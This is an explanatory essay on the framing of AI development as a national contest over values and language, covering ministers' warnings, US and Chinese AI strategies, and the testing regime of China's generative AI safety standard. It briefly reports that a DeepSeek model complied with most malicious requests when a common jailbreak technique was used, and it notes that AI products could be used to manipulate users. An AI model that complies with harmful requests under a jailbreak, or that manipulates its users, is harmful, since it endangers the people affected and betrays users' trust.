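# AI development as a national contest over values and language, and its effect on policy

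## What the claim is and where it came from

Since the late 2010s, governments and AI companies have treated AI development as a matter of national standing. A *race framing* describes it as a competition that one country will win. A *values framing* adds that the winner's models will spread the winner's values, norms or language to their users. Politicians use both when they argue for subsidies, limits on computer chip exports, or national models that work in national languages.

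In November 2026 Pakistan's information technology minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, gave an unusually complete version of the argument. She warned that foreign AI systems could endanger the country's cultural and religious identity by shaping how young people think, Arab News reported in *Pakistan warns foreign AI could threaten cultural, religious identity*. She said large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could reflect the societies that developed them, and cited an analogy that likens their answers to the outlook of a young white man in California. Rulers once tried to change societies by changing their schools, she said, but digital technology can now shape people's thinking without any control over schools. Pakistan is working with private investors and international partners on shared computing infrastructure that would make it less dependent on foreign AI.

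### The argument in four steps

Khawaja's case rests on four claims, and any of them could be true while the next is false.

| Step | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Models carry values: their answers favour some moral, political or cultural views over others. | Do models carry the values of the country that made them? |
| Those values follow the country of the developer. | The same question, put to models from several countries |
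| Widely used models spread those values, or the language they handle best. | Does using a foreign model change a society's norms or language? |
| Therefore a country must lead in AI, or must have a model of its own. | Can developers align a model to a nation's values? What has the framing changed in law and policy, and does it make AI development less safe? |

Evidence that a model carries values does not show that those values are national. Khawaja's young Californian, for example, would be a poor stand-in for most Americans. A model might lean towards the opinions of English speakers because most of its training text was in English, because a company chose a certain tone, or because a law compelled certain answers. These influences come from different countries when a Chinese company trains on English web pages, or when an American one hires people in a third country to judge its model's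 answers.

Showing that models spread values to their users requires a different kind of evidence, because even a careful survey of models' answers doesn't measure whether users come to believe them.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. A national model protects a nation's values only if its makers can align it to them (alignment means making a model behave as some person, group or rule intends). There may also be cheaper remedies, such as adapting an open-weight model, whose published parameters let others run and modify it. Khawaja herself called for more international collaboration and for access to open-source AI. Owning a model and leading in AI are also different aims. A country that wants its own model may only wish to keep foreign norms out, while a country that wants to lead for the sake of its values hopes its norms will spread abroad, which is what the first country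 fears.

Ghana's communications minister, Sam Nartey George, warned in MyJoyOnline's *Sam George tasks KNUST to develop Twi AI model* that AI could bring about "an extinction of our indigenous African languages", and he wants Ghanaian universities to build the country's models. Khawaja fears that a foreign model will work well enough for young people to absorb its outlook, whereas George objects that foreign models work badly in Ghanaian languages, so a farmer who speaks no English cannot use them. Companies also make the case for national AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips a country would use to build its own models, said in remarks quoted by The American Bazaar that a country's intelligence encodes its people's history, culture and values, and that to outsource all of it "makes no sense".

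### Where values and language enter a model

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, until it is good at predicting what comes next. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, point out that this text holds linguistic biases and cultural assumptions before the company makes any choice about values. The model becomes most fluent in the languages that appear most in the text, and much of what it learns about a small country may come from what outsiders wrote about it in English. *Who Defines Reality*, an opinion piece on the Chinese news site City News Service, describes how whatever is frequent in the data comes to look normal, and nobody notices that it was a choice.

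The written form of some languages leaves out differences in pronunciation that change a word's meaning. George's example is the word "nu" in Ga and Dangbe, which can mean man, water or drink depending on its pronunciation. His conclusion that foreign developers cannot interpret the word goes too far, because a model can often recover the meaning from the neighbouring words, as a human reader does. The example does support a need for more text and recordings in Ga, whoever collects them.

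A tokeniser cuts text into the units a model reads and writes. Developers usually build its stock of units from a sample of text, so common strings in well-covered languages get their own units. An English-heavy tokeniser cuts "How are you?" into four units: three words and a question mark. The same greeting in Amharic, addressed to a man, is "እንዴት ነህ?". If the tokeniser has no units for Amharic, it falls back on bytes, the small blocks in which computers store text. The standard encoding uses three bytes for each of the six Amharic letters and one each for the space and question mark, so the greeting becomes twenty units. This is the worst case, and a tokeniser with some Amharic in its sample will use fewer. Still, companies commonly charge by the unit and a model can process only a limited number at once, so speakers of poorly covered languages pay more and can fit in less text. This disadvantage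 comes from how the tokeniser handles a language and doesn't give the model a moral opinion, which is one reason to keep the argument about language separate from the argument about values.

In post-training, the next stage, developers first show the model examples of good answers. They then have people, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and train the model towards the preferred one. According to Mukherjee and Mathew, the model takes on judgments about what is "safe" or "appropriate" at this stage. Developers can deliberately introduce their values through the rules they write for the people who compare answers.

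Two more layers are outside the model's parameters. System instructions are text that the provider places before every conversation, such as an order to decline a certain subject. An output filter is a separate program that checks the finished answer and may block it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine avoids the provider's instructions and filters, but the effects of pretraining and post-training remain. The same model can therefore seem strict in the company's app and much looser on a researcher's computer, so anyone testing it for "national values" has to state whether they used the app or the downloaded model.

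A model's moral and political leanings may also change with the language of the prompt, according to research reported by City News Service. If so, a single model has several sets of leanings, and it is harder to say which of them its country is exporting. The same article explains why people outside a few countries worry: Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones.

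### From book scanning to a "values competition"

The fear that foreign machines will select and rank a people's knowledge is older than language models. In December 2004 Google announced that it would digitise 15 million books from five research libraries in the United States and Britain. Jean-Noël Jeanneney, the president of France's national library, responded in *Le Monde* the next month. The Australian Book Review quotes his warning of "a crushing American dominance in the definition of the idea" that future generations would have of the world. On 16 March 2005 President Jacques Chirac asked him and the culture minister to study how to put French and European collections online quickly. According to ArtsJournal's *France*, Jeanneney wanted Europe to control the ranking of search results as well as the scanning.

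Jeanneney had some evidence. In May 2005 he searched Google's collection for Hugo, Dante, Cervantes and Goethe and found only English translations. Bearman (2006), in *Jean-Noël Jeanneney's Critique of Google*, repeated the exercise in October 2006. A search for "france revolution" produced nothing in French until the 239th result. With the French spelling "révolution", more than 50 English books still came ahead of the first French one. Both men were arguing a case and ran only a few searches, but anybody could repeat them, and they do show that the results were skewed toward English. They did not measure what readers came to believe. Bearman also doubted that the ranking Jeanneney wanted would be any less culturally biased, and thought it would merely appeal more to European policymakers.

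The campaign influenced funding, and Bearman credits Jeanneney with helping to bring about the European Digital Library and a European research programme in search technology. The best-known search project of the period was Quaero, which France and Germany began together. Germany soon left for its own programme, and Quaero never became a rival to Google. The Institute for the Future of the Book was already writing of a "digitization space race" between American companies and European bureaucracies. Emmanuel Macron has since applied the French argument to language models. In remarks that Grabien's *Macron* records, he said the big risk was a global AI trained entirely on English.

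The idea of AI as a rivalry between great powers has a separate origin. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol while sixty million people watched. The investor Ian Hogarth, in *AI Nationalism* (2018), called the match a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. In 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. GZERO Media's *What is the "AI race" anyway?* (2026) cites Putin's remark alongside Donald Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins". Putin and, for the most part, Hogarth were talking about power.

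Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics, which he called AI nationalism, as states came to treat AI as a matter of national power. He reasoned that the country that invested best might end up with the strongest economy, that the one that invested earliest might gain military supremacy, and that more general AI might speed up science, which he thought the most destabilising of the three. Governments would respond by protecting "domestic champions", and he listed nine measures open to them, from research grants to nationalisation. His test case was DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale and whether it should buy the company back.

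The essay mentions values almost in passing. Hogarth wrote that a stronger Britain would have a seat at the table, where its "economic interests and values" would count. He comes closest to the cultural argument when he worries about dependence. Countries without AI companies could not tax the profits and might have to rely on America or China for welfare payments, which he called a new kind of colonialism. He did not want the future he predicted and hoped AI would become a global public good. He borrowed George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which defends a way of life, and nationalism, which seeks power over others, and he considered a defensive "AI patriotism" in smaller countries useful for a time. Later writers have given his term "AI nationalism" other meanings. *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024) narrows it to policies that hamper the production or trade of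 foreign AI, whether or not a government intends that effect.

By the end of 2018 journalists were using a more warlike phrase, "AI cold war". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review by He and Heeks of 62 academic publications and major policy documents, traces the phrase to an article in *Wired* that October. Most of the support it found for the phrase concerned national security, but some concerned ideology. Some American analysts thought that AI might tilt the contest between democracies and authoritarian states, because governments can use it for surveillance and administration.

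The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 members, put that idea in an official report in 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, who had been running Google when Jeanneney attacked it. "The AI competition is also a values competition," Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the report. They went on to say that China used AI for repression and surveillance at home and, increasingly, abroad, and that democracies should build privacy-protecting standards into the technology and agree on norms for its use. The executive summary of the commission's *Final Report* also calls for a coalition of allies to strengthen democratic norms and defend the integrity of technical standards.

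Defense One (2021) reported that the commissioners spoke of instilling AI with "American values" when they presented their work. In the chapter on democratic values, however, they call for more oversight and transparency in the American government's own use of AI. They do not argue in either the letter or the summary that a foreign system's answers would change the outlook of the people who consult it. Jeanneney made that argument about a search engine, and Khawaja now makes it about chatbots. The 2021 sentence is about how states use AI, so it does not support this argument. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, later called the commission's report the epitome of AI nationalism, by which it mainly meant arms-race rhetoric.

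### How often the press wrote of a race

Two studies from Georgetown University tried to measure how common the race framing had become. In the first, the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* between 2012 and 2019. It looked for a "competition frame", meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, including companies. The number of articles using the frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most used it to explain the state of the world. In those that used it to urge a change of course, the American voices came mainly from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department, and the foreign institutions that appeared most often were the French and Russian governments.

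In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) then widened the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. A program counted the competition frame wherever a mention of AI appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry". It found 1,702 uses, compared with 688 for a world without work, 670 for an economic gold rush and 480 for killer robots. Competition was the most common of the four frames, but in 2020 it appeared in only 1.3 per cent of articles on AI. Its share again peaked in 2015 and then levelled out.

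PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, supplied 28 per cent of the AI articles and 380 of the 1,702 uses, and articles with the frame mentioned Google more than any other organisation. Much of the "race" was thus ordinary business rivalry. The database lacked *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, which probably wrote a good deal about China. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles and found six in which the keyword search had missed a frame. They treat this as reassuring, but at that rate, 2.4 per cent, the search would have missed a frame in about 3,000 articles across the whole collection, nearly as many as the 3,207 in which it found any. On that rough estimate, the four frames together appeared in about one AI article in twenty. The search terms covered rivalry but not values, so the count cannot show how many of those articles claimed that the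 winner's norms would spread.

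## The case that democracies must build the leading models

The American commission of 2021 worried mainly about how governments would use AI. Since 2024 the heads of two leading AI companies have gone further, claiming that the survival of democracy may depend on which country builds the most capable models. One of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI, wrote in *The Washington Post* in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies would build a global AI and open it to others, or authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he added, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024).

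Altman called for a coalition under American leadership. Companies would guard their models against theft, and the country would build far more data centres and power plants. Washington would set clear rules for chip exports and foreign investment. Governments would also find new ways to agree on norms, perhaps by copying ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses, which the US government set up in 1998. He thought agreeing on norms would mean talking to China. The op-ed makes the values framing explicit. The Christian Science Monitor quotes him as writing that the contest is also about "exporting the values that the technology upholds".

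In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, described how such a coalition might win. Under his "entente strategy", democracies would secure the AI supply chain, expand quickly, and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. Their lead would bring military superiority (the "stick"), and they would offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to any country that supported the coalition, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Max Tegmark, a physicist who writes about the risks of AI, observed that the idea was gaining ground among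 people in national security, AI safety and the technology industry.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued along similar lines in 2024, with more urgency. OpenAI had fired him that April after he raised security concerns, according to Aalborg University, and he later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He proposed that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer China a deal. The United States would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits, in return for limits on the spread of the technology and common safety rules. That deal would leave the Communist Party in power, whereas Amodei wants AI to help dissidents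 everywhere through services that dictators cannot block.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes the export side of this programme. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) highlights the plan's focus on "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack". A stack is the layers a customer needs to run AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

### Why a lead would matter so much

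Every version of this case assumes that AI greatly strengthens whoever controls it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei imagines 100 million AI workers in one country's data centres, each cleverer than a Nobel laureate. The government assigns ten million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence. An opponent three years behind, he writes, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. This thought experiment concerns what the models can do. A model with no opinion on free speech could still plan a drone campaign for its owner, so this part of the case would hold even if every model gave the same answers to moral questions.

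Three years is a long lead, and Aschenbrenner thinks a few months might be enough, because AI may come to do most AI research. The country with the better system would then improve it faster, and the gap would widen until nobody could close it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and traces it through several writers. The doctrine assumes that the owners can keep control of such a system and that rivals cannot copy it. Anthropic's own complaints make the second assumption doubtful. The company accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models, then training their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation. If distillation works as well as Anthropic says, a lead shrinks for as long as the leader sells access to its best models.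 The leader could stop selling, but it would then give up some of the money and influence that the lead was supposed to bring.

The fear that authoritarian rule could become permanent rests on the possibility that AI could replace the people who enforce it. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse orders. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes how AI might remove that limit. Drone swarms could suppress a protest without conscripts. A surveillance system could read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and a chatbot could use what it had learned about a person over years to influence their opinions. He adds that even a balance of power between countries would not help the people inside a repressive one, since they would have no powerful AI of their own.

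This last point is a problem for the strategy. A government that is two years behind gets the same tools two years later, and an American lead does not by itself stop it from using them at home. To prevent that, the democracies would have to deny it the technology permanently or use their lead to force a change. Amodei expects a dominant coalition to "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses. He says much less about how it would do this to a country with nuclear weapons, though he doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against very advanced AI.

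Altman and Anthropic also argue that early choices last. Anthropic says that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for developing and using it. Altman's precedent is the internet, where early American investment in cables kept the country at the centre of the industry for decades. ICANN is a fair example of an institution that one government founded and the rest of the world came to use. But China connected to the same internet and built extensive censorship on top of it, and Amodei himself mentions theories that the internet has helped authoritarian governments more than democratic ones. The precedent suggests that a leading country can design the institutions, but that its values won't necessarily spread with them.

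Anthropic is also uneasy about the word "race", which it says gives "the false impression that there is a finish line". It prefers the idea of a continuing contest for advantage. That probably describes better how countries compete over technology, but it weakens the case for haste, because a later competitor can replace early standards if the contest has no end. Yet in the same paper, Anthropic urges policymakers to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months while they still can.

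Kennedy (2025) argues in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* that a country with no stake in the rivalry could not lead instead. Mark Kennedy, who directs the Wahba Institute for Strategic Competition, told a conference at Harvard that only the United States and China combine advanced models, computing power and cloud services that reach the whole world. He counts the dominance of English in training data, which Ghana's minister and Jeanneney complained of, as an American advantage. Amodei considers whether everyone could slow down so that nobody leads. He argues that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that no one has a means of enforcing an agreement with them.

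Kennedy's evidence shows that no third country could soon match the two leaders. Altman goes further with "no third option," which suggests that every other country must choose a side. But a government can buy an American service for its schools and run a Chinese open-weight model in its ministries. Kennedy replies, citing former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, that countries can no longer take full part in both systems. To the extent that this is true, American export rules are part of the reason.

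### Containment and diffusion

People who accept this case still disagree about which technology to export. *Containment* means denying China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. *Diffusion* means getting the rest of the world, and in some versions China too, to use American technology.

Amodei is the best-known advocate of containment. He calls a ban on selling chips, chip-making tools and data centres to the Chinese Communist Party perhaps the most important step. He rejects the argument that such sales help America "win" by spreading its technology, comparing this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. In June 2026 he criticised treating AI as an ordinary trade issue. By July he was calling for tighter controls on distillation as well as chips, though not for a blanket ban, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

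In April 2025 Kennedy made the case for diffusion, arguing that countries unable to get the American technology they wanted would turn to Chinese suppliers: "Every country America excludes, China will include." American rules then gave only 18 countries unrestricted access to advanced chips, and he complained that they left out India, Israel and many members of NATO. The following month Altman told a Senate committee that he wanted the whole world to use an American stack, "from the chips at the bottom to the applications on the top". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI is wrapping itself in the American flag to sell democratic AI* reported the remark and took a sceptical view of how well the patriotism suited the company's business.

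For most countries the two strategies are compatible. Kennedy supports the restrictions on China. Anthropic wants tighter controls on China and more exports to everyone else, and Altman's op-ed asked for both. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* draws a sharper contrast between the two companies. It places Amodei at the hawkish end on chips, while Altman pairs export controls with sales of American AI to friendly states. It also points out that those states are roughly OpenAI's potential market.

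Supporters of diffusion and containment disagree mainly over sales to China. Suppose a Chinese AI company wants to buy 50,000 advanced American chips. A supporter of diffusion can argue that the sale keeps the company on American hardware and takes a customer away from Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, while refusing would push China to develop its own chips sooner and spread its own standards with them. A supporter of containment can answer that the company will use the chips to train a model that its government can take over at any time. Both want democratic values to shape AI, but they reach opposite decisions because supporters of diffusion think the technology carries those values, while Amodei thinks the government that controls the finished model does.

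Amodei's argument is stronger on chips, because the same chip can train a censored model or an uncensored one. Selling chips may bring revenue, and leverage because the supplier can threaten to stop, but it doesn't spread the seller's values. The case for diffusion is stronger for models, because a model's makers influence its answers. Kennedy gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-source model, he says, ties users to censored data and Chinese infrastructure. Both complaints apply to anyone who uses DeepSeek's app. Someone who downloads the model and runs it on a server in Nairobi doesn't depend on Chinese infrastructure, but still gets any censorship that came from its training.

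Whether containment works depends partly on how much computing power each side has. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another estimate is that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. Executives of Chinese AI companies say that a shortage of chips holds them back. Anthropic answers the fear that controls drive China to make its own chips by saying that Beijing's big subsidy programmes began years before the controls did.

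Yet by Anthropic's account, Chinese models are only months behind. It blames smuggling, distillation, and the use of American chips in data centres outside China. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, so the claim of large-scale smuggling has some basis. But supporters of export controls can use this explanation to defend them whatever happens, by crediting the controls if China falls behind and blaming loopholes if it keeps up. A fairer test would be to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies obtain by each route and how much worse their models would be without it. Anthropic, which would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, offers no such estimate.

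Its two scenarios for 2028 have a related problem. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies write the rules. In the bad one, Chinese models are a few months behind, roughly where Anthropic puts them now, so what makes that scenario worse than the present must be more powerful models on both sides, faster adoption by the Chinese state and army, and cheap Chinese data centres across poorer countries. Tighter chip controls might slow all of these, but they would not stop a government in Africa or South-East Asia from choosing a slightly worse model at a much lower price, the outcome that worries Kennedy.

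### Would an American company's victory be a democratic one?

Altman writes that "democratic AI" is ahead because the American political system left companies, entrepreneurs and academics free to innovate. This definition is about where the technology comes from, and doesn't require that voters have a say in how a model answers or who may use it. OpenAI used another definition in May 2025, when it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers partner governments data centres and local versions of ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press reports that the programme defines democratic AI as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles. That is a better definition, but it doesn't mention nationality, so a Brazilian company could meet it even if an American one did not.

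Altman has since given part of an answer. In February 2026 he argued that concentrating advanced AI in a single company or nation would be dangerous, according to Business Today's *AI for all* (2026). ForkLog reports that he has also said democratic processes, and not only AI laboratories, should settle the most important decisions about the technology. Both statements are hard to object to, but neither specifies a decision that OpenAI would hand over. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* made a similar complaint in 2024. The group, which lobbied Congress for safety rules, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but thought them insufficient on their own. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, draws a different conclusion from the same danger. Axios reports that in July 2026 he presented widely available "personal superintelligence"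 as a safeguard against a few companies and governments controlling the future.

Amodei concedes more than Altman does. He names AI companies among the actors who might abuse AI to seize power, although he finds this "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. He says a company could use its products to brainwash its customers. He wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models before release, and a government able to block the dangerous ones. He also points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Only the testing and the power to block a release would bind an unwilling company, and both would require Congress to pass laws. In January 2026 he wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest measures Anthropic had proposed. So the lead he wants may come well before the restraints that would make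 it democratic.

The same worry applies to the American government. Amodei ranks democracies that compete in AI second on his list of threats, after the Chinese Communist Party, and says that safeguards are already eroding in some of them. He compares a well-armed democracy to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. In June 2026 he also called for a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and a law to stop the government buying personal data for bulk surveillance.

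These are serious proposals, and they answer the charge that Amodei trusts the United States blindly, but a difficulty remains. If AI can make a dictatorship permanent in China, it can do so in the United States, and no outside power could check a government that turned authoritarian while far ahead of everyone else. Amadori and colleagues raise a similar doubt when they note that nobody knows whether a state that won the race could keep its own politics stable. The best protection in Amodei's scheme is the coalition, whose members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards. But he also wants each member to keep full authority over its own affairs, and he does not explain what the others should do if the strongest one broke the rules. They would have some leverage, since the chip industry depends on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

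### Would a Chinese lead be much worse?

Writers in this camp sometimes treat the case against China as obvious, but Amodei argues for it. He says he bears China no animus and singles it out because it alone combines great strength in AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring against ethnic minorities. It also cites the sale of such technology to other autocrats and the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate drone swarms. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats Amodei's reasoning about China as an example of the nationalism it warns against. Calling his reasoning nationalist doesn't answer the evidence from Xinjiang, which is equally troubling whatever his nationality.

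That evidence is strong on how the Chinese government treats people under its control. Amodei says they are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression, and may suffer it by default. Who leads matters to them only if the leader can and will act against that repression, and under Aschenbrenner's deal it would promise not to. The export of surveillance tools is real evidence of harm to people elsewhere, though the governments that buy the tools choose to do so. The fear of conquest is more speculative. Amodei infers it mainly from what very advanced AI would make possible, and says little about what China's leaders intend. He would reply that nobody should bet on the good intentions of a government with that much power. This is a reasonable principle, and countries outside the coalition could apply it to the United States.

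Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. An American government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around its restrictions, against 8 per cent for American models. That gap is large, though it comes from a single technique and one company's model, and it gives the United States a reason to want the safer developers in front. But it is little evidence of authoritarian values, because a model that will do almost anything for anyone poses a different danger from one that enforces the wishes of the Communist Party.

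## China's case: socialist values at home, AI as a public good abroad

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required anyone offering such a service to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the Measures as the regulation that directly governs these services, while technical documents supply the practical detail. Chinese officials talk to other countries about open-source models, training for poorer countries and respect for every civilisation. The domestic and foreign positions are compatible if each state may set its own norms for AI and no single power sets them for everyone.

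### From twelve values to 31 risks

The party's list of core socialist values has twelve entries, including prosperity, democracy, harmony, freedom, the rule of law and patriotism. These give an engineer very little to test, since a chatbot could praise harmony in every answer and still anger the government. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, instead lists 31 "safety risks" to keep out of a model's answers.

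Eight of them come under the heading of core socialist values:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or "harming the national image"
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
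- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that Chinese law prohibits

Nine more are kinds of discrimination, for example by gender, age, belief or ethnicity. Most of the rest are commercial wrongs and violations of other people's rights, such as copyright infringement, defamation and breaches of privacy.

Most of these requirements would be familiar to an AI safety team in California. The distinctive ones protect the state, its image and its unity. The ban on false information may also be distinctive, if the government decides what is false. The test checks only for prohibited content, so a model could do very well without recommending socialism or discussing politics at all.

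### How the test works

A provider first samples every source of training data, such as a website or a purchased collection, before and after collecting from it. It may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and it has to filter everything it keeps. A provider that trains on foreign text must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, though the standard gives no ratio. "Foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

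Next, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks in every language the service supports. Each risk under core socialist values or discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and every other risk needs at least 20. To test refusals, the provider also collects at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The provider updates all of these questions at least once a month. Testers draw random samples of them and mark the model's responses.

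| What testers check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, for each type, such as text or images | 4,000 items by hand, and 10 per cent of the data by software | 96 per cent clean by hand, 98 per cent by software |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90 per cent of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | The model refuses at least 95 per cent |
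| Questions the model should answer | 300 | The model refuses at most 5 per cent |

The 90 per cent mark is in the body of the standard, while the other figures in the table come from an appendix of reference methods. The 90 per cent mark is looser than it looks because it is an average over all the risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 150 in total on subversion, national security and separatism. A model that gave forbidden answers to all 150 and to no others would score about 92.5 per cent and pass, but it would probably fail on refusals. At least 60 of the 500 questions that a model should refuse concern the same three risks, and answering them all would lower its refusal rate to about 88 per cent.

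A model also can't pass by refusing to discuss politics, because the questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Some cases are easy to judge. The model should refuse to write a pamphlet calling for revolution, and it should explain how the legislature elects the president. A question about the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward is harder, because the model should answer questions about history, but a frank answer might harm the national image. The provider writes its own procedure for judging such cases, and since it also needs the regulator's goodwill, it has good reason to prefer the official account. The test thus favours safe answers over refusals, and an ordinary user may find a safe answer harder to notice than a refusal.

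The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. So a provider can't reach 90 per cent by adding a strict filter to an unsafe model. It has to change the model itself, and the standard suggests doing so by further training on examples that human annotators have checked for safety.

The provider of a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file or register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before releasing it to the public. A company with its own model files the model, while a company that builds an app on a model already on file only registers the app. The standard supports both processes. After release, the provider monitors what people type, suspends users who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and tests the model again after every important update.

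How strictly officials apply these requirements is less certain. The standard, GB/T 45654, is recommended rather than compulsory, as the "T" indicates, but a company that ignored it would need another way to satisfy the regulator. The Georgetown researchers who published the English translation think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

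### The offer to other countries

China set out its international position on AI in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, summarise it as a call for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI. In the Initiative, China also asks those who supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. China later described AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" in its action plan, published in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

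Xi Jinping made China's case himself at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual event he had never attended before. He spoke on 17 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The signing ceremony for a new international organisation had taken place the day before.

Xi (2026) said in *Full text* that AI "should not erode or undermine" the diversity of civilisations or the uniqueness of each country's culture. Pakistan's minister expressed the same fear, and both assumed that models carry values. Xi wanted "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country's solo performance. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which sounds like a complaint about American chip controls, though he didn't name them. He said that "humanity's common values" should shape AI, but did not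 mention core socialist values.

Chinese state media are blunter, describing American technology controls as an "AI Iron Curtain". Global Times, a state newspaper, claims that Chinese open-source models are dismantling it. The newspaper could point to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on the first day of the conference. By Lim and Wen's account, it rivals leading American systems on several benchmarks. A Global Times article warns of a tiny elite that escapes to Mars, and it objects to the word "race" but ends by explaining who the "real winner" will be. It also quotes an American investor who thinks closed models cost $26 to $56 for a million units of text, compared with 50 cents to a dollar for open ones. Even if the investor exaggerates the price gap, it would matter a great deal to a health ministry with a small budget.

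Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it's hard to keep anyone from using it. A published model comes close, since any number of people can download Kimi K3 and Moonshot can't take the copies back. But the chips and electricity needed to run it are private goods, and the American controls restrict chips. A free model helps a country that can't afford the closed ones, but the country still needs a data centre to run it.

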